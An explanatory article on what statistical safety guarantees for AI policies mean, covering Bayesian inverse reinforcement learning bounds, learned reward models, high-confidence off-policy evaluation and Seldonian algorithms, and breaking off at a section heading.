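# What a statistical safety guarantee means when it rests on a learned model of human intent

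## What are a safety guarantee and a learned model of human intent?

A statistical safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that some measure of harm or poor performance stays below a limit, with a percentage that expresses how reliable the limit is. Engineers can compute the guarantee from measurements when they can measure the harm directly, but often they cannot. No instrument can measure how far a car's driving departs from what its passenger wants, or how harmful a paragraph of text is. In such cases, researchers first infer what people want from what they do, then compute the guarantee from the result. The inference requires a model of the person, and errors in that model carry over into the guarantee.

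Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early practical method of this kind. They tried it on a simulated highway, where a car moves faster than the surrounding traffic and has to change lanes to avoid it. The method received one demonstration of collision-free driving, 100 steps long. For one way of driving that they wanted to assess, it produced a guarantee that amounts to this (the figure is an average over 20 runs):

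> With 95% confidence, the 0.95-value-at-risk of this policy's loss is at most 0.85.

The guarantee limits the value-at-risk of a loss to 0.85. It uses two percentages, which happen to be equal but have different sources of randomness.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action a system takes, or with what probability, in each situation. This one avoided other cars and preferred the right-hand lane. A reward function R scores situations by how well they serve what someone wants, here the demonstrator, a program that stood in for a human driver. The return is the sum of the scores along one journey, usually with a discount factor below 1 so that later scores count for less. The expected return V(π, R) of a policy π averages the return over everything that chance decides, such as where other cars appear. Policy loss is the gap between the policy and the best one available:

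loss(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R)

where "best" stands for the policy with the highest expected return under R. Doubling every reward changes no decision but doubles every loss, so a loss figure means little until someone fixes the scale. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the weights in the reward function to have absolute values that sum to one. With their discount factor of 0.9, no policy can then lose more than 10, which makes 0.85 a fairly small loss.

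Users of the method do not know the demonstrator's true R, so they cannot compute the loss itself. The method gives them a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, and each reward function in it implies a loss. The 0.95-value-at-risk is the level that 95% of those losses stay below, so this percentage describes uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants. The "95% confidence" comes from the computer's sampling. The program draws a finite sample of reward functions from the posterior, and another sample would give a slightly different estimate of the value-at-risk. The method therefore picks a limit high enough to exceed the posterior's actual value-at-risk in about 95% of samples.

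Other guarantees place the randomness elsewhere. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, work with language models and prove a statement of the form

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is the expected harm score of the model's responses minus a tolerance, and δ is a small number that the user picks. The probability ranges over the data sets that the procedure might have received. A percentage that counts repeated data sets makes the limit a confidence bound, while a percentage of posterior probability makes it a credible bound, and the two can come apart.

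In all these cases the bound applies to an average over journeys or responses. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly states its guarantee in terms of expected total cost. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and model sampling, every policy the algorithm selects keeps its expected total cost under the limit. A single run can still exceed the limit, whatever the value of δ.

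### From behaviour to a reward function

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function that might explain it. The Bayesian version dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to treat an expert's actions as evidence and to update a probability distribution over rewards with Bayes' rule:

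P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

D is the human data. P(R) is the prior, the probability of each reward function R before anyone looks at the data. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if R is what the person wants. The posterior P(R | D) is proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood.

They wanted a whole distribution because behaviour seldom identifies a single reward. In their small example, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random back to itself or to one of two others. The expert may value that state or one of the other two, and the behaviour would look the same. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that systems that applied inverse reinforcement learning at real-world scale, in areas such as map navigation and autonomous driving, generally learn a single best-fitting reward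 function. A single function hides both this ambiguity and the uncertainty that comes from having few demonstrations. These systems learn only one function partly because earlier Bayesian methods needed too much computation for anything but small problems. The method of Bajgar and colleagues approximates a posterior from the raw pixels of video games.

The likelihood needs a rule that connects wanting to doing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural model and point out that no method can do without one. The usual rule for demonstrations assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options exponentially more often:

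P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in situation s. Q(s, a) is the expected return under R if the person takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps. The consistency parameter β (Brown and Niekum write c) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the data are equally likely under every reward function and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows without limit, the probability of any suboptimal action approaches zero, and in the limit each observed action rules out every reward function under which it isn't optimal.

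*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person who on average comes within some margin of the best available reward. A wider margin gives a smaller β. This makes the formula a reasonable default when all we know about someone is that they do roughly well, but it does not show that real lapses follow the same pattern.

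People can also compare two options instead of demonstrating anything. The standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a judge prefers option A to option B when their rewards are r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all predictions unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common kind of reward model for language models. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and training adjusts a network until its scores predict their picks. This training usually produces one fitted function and no posterior. A learned cost model, which scores how harmful an output is, uses the same formula with judgements of harm instead of quality.

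Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas are the same formula applied to different sets of options. In a comparison, the person sees both options, but in a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and the researcher has to guess what those were. The formula also covers switching a robot off, which is a choice of the trajectory that stops at that point over the one the robot was about to complete.

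Learning from comparisons also takes much less computation, because scoring two finished trajectories requires no planning. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports drawing 100,000 reward functions from the posterior for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. The older method has to solve the game again for each candidate reward function, which would have taken more than ten hours per candidate on a graphics processor.

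### The three parts of a model of intent

To make the space of reward functions manageable, researchers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φ measures one property of the situation, and its weight w is how much the person cares about that property, negative if they dislike it. The features can be arbitrarily complicated. Brown and colleagues, for example, took 64 from a neural network that had learned to summarise game screens. Once the features are fixed, learning what someone wants means learning the weights.

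A model of intent therefore consists of a feature space, a prior and a model of choice, and each enters the guarantee at a different point.

The feature space determines which losses the bound can include. In the highway experiment, the reward could depend on the car's lane, including off-road lanes, and on whether the car was in a collision. The simulator also tracked tailgating, but the reward features did not include it. So no reward function that the method considers penalizes a policy for following other cars too closely, unless doing so leads to a crash.

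The prior matters most where the data leave a question open. Brown and Niekum's second example is a grid of white and red cells, where one demonstration shows that red is worse than white but not how much worse. The range of plausible differences comes largely from the prior, as does any high quantile of the loss for a policy that crosses red cells. They used a uniform prior and left alternatives to future work. Ramachandran and Amir had already listed several priors: a uniform prior for someone with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most situations hardly matter, and a beta distribution where a few goals carry most of the reward.

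The choice model determines how much each observed action or preference shifts the posterior. A high β makes a few actions strong evidence and tends to narrow the spread of losses, which lowers the bound, while a low β leaves the spread wide. The same demonstration can therefore support a tight or a loose guarantee depending on β, which describes the person's reliability and which somebody has to choose or estimate.

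These assumptions are useful, though Brown and Niekum also computed a limit without a likelihood or a prior. They compared how often each policy and the demonstration met each feature, then assumed that the demonstrator cared only about the feature with the largest difference.

| Policy | Collisions (average) | Limit from feature counts alone | Limit from the reward posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
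| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count limit ranks the only safe policy last because the demonstrator had wandered between lanes while the safe policy kept to the right, and lane features are active far more often than the collision feature. The posterior ranks the three policies correctly because it accounts for what the demonstrator did when a collision was possible. Dropping the model of intent would remove its errors, but also the information that made the bound useful.

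### A choice between two routes

A simpler example has the same parts. A person travels regularly between two places and can take a slower, safer route or a faster, riskier one. In 100 trips, they take the safer route 76 times. A delivery system that will plan journeys for this person must infer from those choices how much safety matters to them.

The feature space has two entries, travel time and crash risk. The reward difference between the routes is the weight on safety times the risk avoided, minus the weight on time times the minutes lost. Write Δ for that difference. With only two options, the Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas coincide apart from the explicit β:

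P(safer route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Δ))

A prior over the weights completes the model. The policy is the system's rule for picking routes, and its loss is how much worse those routes serve the person, on average, than the best ones would. A guarantee would put an upper limit on that loss and give the probability that the limit holds. The choice model treats the 24 faster trips as random departures from a steady preference, but they may not have been.

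Transport economists have long asked people questions of this type. In *Stated preference in the valuation of interurban road safety*, Rizzi and De Dios Ortúzar asked interviewees in Chile to choose among routes with different travel times, tolls and risks for a hypothetical trip, and used the answers to estimate the value of a statistical life on the country's motorways. Kavta, Sharif Azadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a route-choice experiment with food delivery riders in *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes*. Reward learning and economics also share some mathematics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the Bradley–Terry formula as a binary logit, a standard model of choice in economics. Reward learning thus draws on an established way of measuring preferences, but a machine then acts on the estimate.

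### Three claims behind one percentage

Suppose the delivery system comes with a 95% guarantee. Its developers might mean that they calculated the limit correctly from the features, the prior, the model of choice and the 76 trips in 100. Mathematicians and programmers can check this without meeting the person. For example, Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, their sampling procedure comes close to the posterior in a reasonable number of steps. The proof concerns the sampler, so it would hold just as well for a badly chosen model of the expert.

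The developers might instead mean that the bound holds if the model is right. The bound then limits a person's actual loss, provided that the person weighs time and risk as the model assumes and departs from the better route as often as β implies. The theorem of Chittepu and colleagues is also conditional, since it assumes that the average harm score follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts do not change after training. But it defines harm as the output of the learned cost model, so it stays true even if that model tracks real harm badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device, and treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Skalse and Abate go further and hold that no realistic behavioural model will ever be entirely free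 of misspecification.

"The system is safe" is a claim about the world. It is true only if the model is accurate enough for the purpose, the features include the harms that matter, the conditions of use resemble those behind the data, and a low average loss is an acceptable standard. The researchers had some independent evidence for it on the simulated highway, because they could run the policy with the limit of 0.85 and found that it caused no collisions. The delivery system's developers could count crashes too, but they could not learn from the count whether they had traded this person's time against risk as the person would have wished.

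## What does a high-confidence guarantee assert when the reward is observed?

The delivery system's developers can directly observe whether each parcel arrived on time. If only on-time arrival mattered, nobody would need to infer a reward, and a guarantee could rest on delivery records. The remaining uncertainty would be about how well an untried policy would perform.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses this uncertainty with records from a different policy. It presents a method for settings such as online advertising, where running a bad policy costs money. A user supplies a set of trajectories (records of situations, actions and rewards) from the old policy, a new policy and a confidence level. The method returns a confidence bound, a number that the new policy's expected return exceeds with at least that confidence.

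### Reweighting the old records

Suppose the old policy takes the slower route with probability 0.8 and the faster one with probability 0.2, while a new policy would take each half the time. If parcels arrive on time on 60% of slower trips and 90% of faster ones, the new policy would be on time 75% of the time. Developers who don't know the on-time rates can still estimate the 75% from the old records. They weight each trip by the new policy's probability of choosing that route, divided by the old policy's. A slower trip gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a faster trip gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average has expected value 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

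Statisticians call this importance sampling. For a trajectory τ with T steps, the ratios multiply:

weighted return = G(τ) × [new(a₁ | s₁) / old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [new(a_T | s_T) / old(a_T | s_T)]

G(τ) is the observed return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and new(a | s) and old(a | s) are the probabilities that the new and old policies take action a in situation s. The product of the ratios equals the probability of the whole trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Both probabilities also contain factors for the environment, such as the chance that a road is congested, but these are the same under both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model of traffic.

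The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. To see why, sum over all the trajectories that the old policy could produce:

Σ Pr(τ | old) × G(τ) × Pr(τ | new) / Pr(τ | old) = Σ Pr(τ | new) × G(τ) = V(new)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the new policy's expected return. This works only if the developers divide by the probabilities the old policy actually used. They have these if they wrote the policy and logged its choices.

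The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old policy never used a certain bridge, trajectories that cross the bridge are missing from the sum. Because returns are never negative, the estimate is then too low, and Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound computed from it remains valid. But missing trajectories also make the expected harm look smaller than it is, so an upper bound on harm can fail. Developers can avoid this by scoring the absence of harm between 0 and 1 and bounding that score from below, which in effect counts every missing trajectory as the worst outcome.

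### From an estimate to a lower bound

An estimate can be right on average and still be badly wrong on a particular data set. If each journey in the delivery example required twenty choices between a faster and a slower road, a journey that always took the faster road would have a weight of about 91 million, and one that always took the slower road would have a weight below 0.0001. Most records would barely affect the estimate, and a rare one could outweigh all the others combined.

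Thomas and colleagues examined this problem on the mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. They generated 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

A concentration inequality limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to fall from its expectation. The simplest is Hoeffding's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

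V(new) ≥ average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the largest value that a weighted return could take. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.004. That would be a small correction if b were 1, but here b is over a billion and the correction runs to millions. The four inequalities that Thomas and colleagues compared differ mainly in how they treat extreme values.

| Inequality | Treatment of extreme values | 95% lower bound |
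|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, divided by n, plus a term for the observed variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest value in the sample | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues' theorem | A cut-off that the user fixes | 0.154 |

All four statements are valid at 95% confidence, but no return can fall below zero, so the two negative bounds are useless.

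The theorem replaces every weighted return above a cut-off c with c itself. Cutting values down can only lower their expectation, so a lower bound for the cut values is also a lower bound for the originals. The empirical Bernstein inequality then applies with c in place of b:

V(new) ≥ average of cut values − √(2v ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where v is the sample variance of the cut values. A high cut-off enlarges the last term, and a low one throws away too much of the average. On the mountain car the best cut-off was about 100, which makes the last term less than 0.01.

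The inequality holds only if the cut-off c is fixed without looking at the records used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore used one twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the result as a safety certificate rather than a symmetric standard error, because it protects against error in only one direction.

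Even the improved bound needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator fitted to records from a large company's website. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and the new policy's true figure was about 0.086. Two million trajectories gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just above the old policy's performance, and five million raised it to 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so the company could have collected that much data within weeks, but few hospitals or robotics laboratories could.

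### Choosing a policy and then testing it

Developers usually want to find a better policy as well as evaluate one, and the search can undermine the bound. If they test two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can reach 10%. Searching through thousands of policies can raise that chance much further.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids the problem by splitting the data. Its algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to search for a single candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass a safety test. The test computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the other four fifths, which the search did not use. If the bound reaches the user's minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution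 Found" and the old policy stays in use.

Records set aside for the test can't help the search, so some later methods try to use the same records for both. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, so that the selection depends only weakly on the particular data, and then corrects the bounds for the remaining dependence. It too keeps the old policy when no candidate passes. However, its safety guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of ever more data, while the 2015 guarantee holds for any sample size.

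In 2019 the same idea became a general framework. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character of Isaac Asimov's, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns from the data D. Chittepu and colleagues took over this design, so their guarantee for language models has the same form. The user chooses δ and g, the measure of undesirable behaviour, and the designer of the algorithm must make the inequality hold. The user doesn't have to know how g will turn out for any particular solution, and only has to recognise bad behaviour in the records.

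The main safety example in the 2019 paper is type 1 diabetes, where a policy is a rule for how much insulin a person injects before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it dangerously, causing confusion, coma or death. Each record covers one day, and harm is measured by the prevalence of low blood sugar that day, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. A new policy must not have higher expected harm than the old one.

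The researchers tested this in 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism. For comparison, they ran an algorithm that estimated each policy's performance by importance sampling and returned the policy with the highest estimate. Its reward already penalised low blood sugar, yet it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, because a penalty in the reward doesn't stop an algorithm from choosing a policy whose estimate is high by luck. The Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it could safely improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. The researchers present the work as a proof of principle and do not recommend either algorithm for direct clinical use.

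An instrument can measure blood sugar, so this guarantee requires no theory of how patients choose. People still had to decide how much worse a dangerously low reading is than a mildly low one, but they wrote that decision as a formula that a doctor could read and dispute.

### What the 95% refers to

The percentage in a Seldonian guarantee is a share of data sets, so a 95% guarantee does not imply that 95% of the policies that pass the test are safe. If a developer submitted only harmful candidates, a test with δ = 0.05 could pass up to one in twenty of them, and every policy that passed would be harmful. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it returns a bad policy with probability at most δ, whereas calling a particular policy safe expresses confidence about that policy given the data.

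The actual error rate can also be far below δ. Thomas and colleagues tested three kinds of bound on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, repeating each test 100,000 times. Bounds from their concentration inequality, at a nominal 95%, never failed, so their coverage was close to 100%, but they were further below the true value than a 95% guarantee requires. Bounds from the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average would vary, failed about 5% of the time, as intended. Bounds from a t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, were too conservative for small samples, but their error rate approached 5% as the sample grew.

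Thomas and colleagues call methods that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because they rely on an assumption that is reasonable but strictly false. For some distributions, their error rate can exceed δ. The 2019 paper uses "quasi-Seldonian" in the same sense, and its supplement applies that label to the insulin algorithm, so the probability stated for that algorithm was approximate.

### Guarantees over repeated updates

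If a company tests a new policy every month and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad one, the company soon has little assurance that no bad policy has passed. A bound for a fixed sample size also loses its stated confidence if developers keep checking it as data arrive and stop as soon as the policy passes.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address both problems with a method called Dejavu. It trains candidates in a simulator and tests them on trajectories that the current safe policy has collected in the real environment. The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before seeing each trajectory, that its weighted cost will be lower than some value m:

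new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (m − Y))

Y is the weighted cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. If the expected cost is m or more, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the expected cost is below m. This limit holds however many bets are made, so developers may check the capital after each batch and stop when they like.

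Dejavu divides a fixed error budget across an unlimited series of tests, in shares of one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, which add up to the whole budget. When a candidate passes its test, the share used for that test becomes available to later ones. In the experiments, the total error allowance was 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The guarantee was therefore at least a 90% probability that no policy ever deployed would have an expected cost over the limit.

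Dejavu stayed within its guarantee on three simulated control tasks with deliberately optimistic training simulators. The 2015 policy-improvement method also stayed safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the betting test, because the older method had to train its candidates on scarce real data, while Dejavu could train in simulation.

Other recent work uses similar tools. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) constructs betting-based lower bounds for problems with one decision per case, and these bounds need no upper limit on the weighted returns. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses bounds that hold at every sample size to find the best of several policies.

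*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the new policy instead of just accepting or rejecting it. It caps the ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the old policy's. The result ranges from nearly the old policy at a low cap to nearly the new one at a high cap. The method uses the old policy's data to choose a cap that meets the user's risk tolerance. In one example, the risk is that a language model makes false claims when answering medical questions. The guarantee limits the expected loss averaged over the data sets that might have set the cap, so some of those data sets can still lead to a policy whose expected loss is over the limit. A Seldonian guarantee limits how often that happens.

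### Saving data with a model of the environment

Importance sampling needs a lot of data, in large part because it doesn't use a model of the environment. In *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), Hanna, Stone and Niekum instead fit a model that predicts the next situation from the current one and the action. They run the new policy in the model and record its average return, then repeat this on resampled data to see how much the average varies. On a version of the mountain car task and one where a point moves between cliffs, their methods reached tight lower bounds with less data than bootstrap methods based on importance sampling alone.

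Bootstrap bounds that rely on a learned model are less strict, because the bootstrap meets the allowed error rate only approximately and the model adds bias from two sources. Where the data contain no example of some action in some situation, the model has to fill the gap with an assumption. The model may also have the wrong form, and more data does not correct this, because the estimate converges to a wrong value while appearing more precise.

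Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the cliff task, where the true motion follows linear equations. When they fitted a model built from nonlinear terms, the bound quickly settled at a level that was too low. That error was cautious, but they warn that a wrong model can equally produce a bound that is too high. They proved a limit on the bias, but it depends on the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract in practice. One remedy is their second method, which uses the model only to reduce the variance of an importance-sampling estimate. With a wrong model, the estimate is less precise but still converges to the true value.

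*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker case. It compares ways of combining real trajectories with synthetic ones from generative models. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the true value of the new policy was −0.56. Importance sampling on the real data gave a 95% interval that was 1.58 wide and contained the true value. Pooling real and synthetic trajectories without correction shrank the interval to 0.008 and excluded the true value, as it did in all four test settings. The paper's own method uses real trajectories to estimate the synthetic data's error and corrects for it. Its interval was 1.19 wide and contained the true value, though the method's guarantee is asymptotic. Where the generative model was poor, the corrected interval was no narrower than one from real data alone.

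The effect of a model's errors therefore depends on where the procedure uses the model. Dejavu's simulator only proposes candidates, so a bad simulator wastes data but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. When a model is used to compute the bound, its errors carry over into the bound. Hanna and colleagues recommend exact methods when safety must be strictly guaranteed and the data are available. They also note that a model may be the only option when nobody knows the old policy's probabilities, as with records of doctors' treatment decisions.

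### What the guarantee still assumes

Even the exact methods depend on conditions that the confidence percentage doesn't account for. One is that the old policy's action probabilities are known. Mandyam and colleagues tested the effect of getting them wrong in an inventory problem, where the old policy chose among eleven actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. When they misstated ten of these probabilities by 0.01, the coverage of their corrected 95% intervals fell from 96% to 90%. With errors of 0.02, it fell to 82%.

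Overlap between the policies matters even when the probabilities are correct. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that weights become large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took. The bounds then become too loose to use unless developers cap the weights. Capping can make an upper limit on cost too low, which is unsafe, and Tangri and Calliess have to assume that the cap never takes effect, although they provide a statistic that shows when it does. Researchers have also not fully settled how to measure overlap. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila and Krishnamurthy (2026) write that the right notion had remained unclear even in the classic linear setting, and they propose a new one.

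The inequalities assume that trajectories are independent. A hundred days of data from one patient contain less information about patients in general than one day from each of a hundred patients, but a formula that accounts only for the sample size n gives both datasets the same weight. Tangri and Calliess point out that many systems run continuously without resets, so their records do not divide into independent trajectories.

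The environment must also stay the same from when the old data are collected to when the new policy is used. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because users' behaviour drifts, and that the guarantees are only approximate under such drift. The records must be accurate as well. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that such guarantees can be extremely sensitive to a few corrupted records.

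Finally, the logged reward has to measure what its users think it measures. A click is logged the same way whether the visitor wanted the product or touched the screen by accident. Doctors can at least check blood sugar readings against what happens to patients. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines human-like values or prevent harms that the user never thought to define.

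## What does the stated percentage cover when the reward is inferred?

When nobody can log the reward, developers have no returns to reweight. Brown and Niekum instead compute their guarantee for the highway car from reward functions sampled from the posterior, and the demonstrated driving affects the guarantee only through that posterior. So, unlike the percentage in off-policy evaluation, neither of the guarantee's two percentages is a share of the data sets that the demonstrator might have produced.

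### From sampled rewards to a reported limit

The user supplies a policy π, the demonstrations, the consistency parameter c and two percentages. Brown and Niekum describe the first, α, as the sensitivity to risk and the second, 1 − δ, as the confidence in the estimate. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy loss Zᵢ = loss(π, Rᵢ).
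3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ, which is 1.645 for 95%.

An example with 10,000 independent samples and both percentages set to 95% shows where k comes from. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the posterior's actual value-at-risk, so the number that do behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a biased coin, averaging 9,500 with a standard deviation of about 22. If the program reported the 9,500th loss, it would underestimate the value-at-risk about half the time. Reporting the 9,536th instead cuts that chance to about 5%, and this sampling error is the only error that δ covers.

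| Independent samples | Rank without an allowance for sampling | Rank reported | Share of samples up to that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 99% |
| 495 | 471 | 478 | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,536 | 95.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 950,358 | 95.04% |

With fewer than 59 samples, no sampled loss ranks high enough to serve as the limit, because even the largest falls below the value-at-risk more than 5% of the time. With more samples, the reported limit settles towards the value-at-risk. A team with a faster computer can draw more samples, so it can expect to report a slightly lower limit from the same demonstrations without learning anything more about the person.

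The two percentages also combine into one probability if the model of intent is right. In that case, the person's true reward function is like one more draw from the posterior, so the true loss is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions when ranked with the N sampled losses. The probability that it is at most the k-th smallest sampled loss is k/(N + 1), which is 96.4% for the 478th of 495.

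### Samples that are not independent

The formula for k assumes independent samples, but the program draws them with a Markov chain. It starts from one set of weights, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change depending on how well the new weights explain the demonstrations. Each set of weights therefore resembles the one before, and 10,000 steps contain less information than 10,000 independent draws. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) gives the standard measure, the effective sample size:

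effective size = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and so on, the correlations add up to 9, and 10,000 draws are worth about 526 independent ones. The program should then report roughly the 9,660th loss instead of the 9,536th. Brown and Niekum reduced this problem in their grid-world tests by running the chain for 10,000 steps, discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th after that, which left 495 samples.

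This is more care than most users of the technique take. Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, note that researchers almost always report such quantiles without any measure of simulation error. In one example, they ran the same sampler 500 times to estimate a median whose true value was zero. With 500 steps per run, 60 runs missed by more than 0.1. With 1,000 steps nine did, and with 4,700 none did.

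Longer runs don't help if the program samples from the wrong distribution. Some fast methods replace the posterior with an approximation that can be too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues point to an earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar, which ties the distribution over rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values and so leaves much less spread than the true posterior. A high quantile of a distribution that is too narrow will usually be too low. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, warn that credible intervals from approximate posteriors may stay miscalibrated however much data there is. The allowance for δ does not cover this error, because it corrects only for the finite number of samples.

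### The stated goal and the computed number

Even a perfectly computed quantile leaves the question of what 95% of a posterior has to do with the one reward function that a person actually has. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish confidence and credible intervals by what is random in each. Applied to a limit L(D) on the loss, computed from demonstrations D, the two definitions are:

confidence bound: for every R, Pr(loss(π, R) ≤ L(D) | R) ≥ 95%, where D varies

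credible bound: for the observed D, Pr(loss(π, R) ≤ L(D) | D) ≥ 95%, where R varies

A frequentist guarantee must hold for every reward function a person might have, including unusual ones. A Bayesian guarantee applies to a single data set and takes its probabilities from the prior and the model of how people choose.

Researchers in this field have sometimes stated the first and computed the second. Brown and colleagues, whose method learns from preferences between trajectories, define a problem that they call high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. The task is to find a lower limit ĝ such that

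Pr(g(π, R*) ≥ ĝ(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ

where R* is the demonstrator's true reward function and g is a measure of performance, such as expected return. Since R* is one fixed function and the user supplies the policy, only the demonstrations are left to vary. On that reading the goal is a confidence bound, like the bounds for off-policy evaluation that inspired it.

Brown and colleagues' method scores the policy under each reward function sampled from the posterior, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for a 95% limit, takes the score 5% of the way up. They call the result a confidence lower bound, but it is a posterior quantile, and it meets the stated goal only if credible bounds happen to have the right coverage for R*. The method also has no separate allowance for sampling error, so its guarantee has one percentage where Brown and Niekum's had two. This matters little, because with 200,000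 independent samples the allowance would move the limit's position in the posterior by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state a goal that matches the computation. Their robot asks for demonstrations until

P(regret(π, R*) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

Regret is the policy's loss divided by the loss of a policy that acts at random, so a user can set ε as a percentage. Because the guarantee is conditioned on D, it is a credible statement in the Bayesian sense, and a posterior quantile can establish it if the model of intent is right.

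### Right on average over the prior

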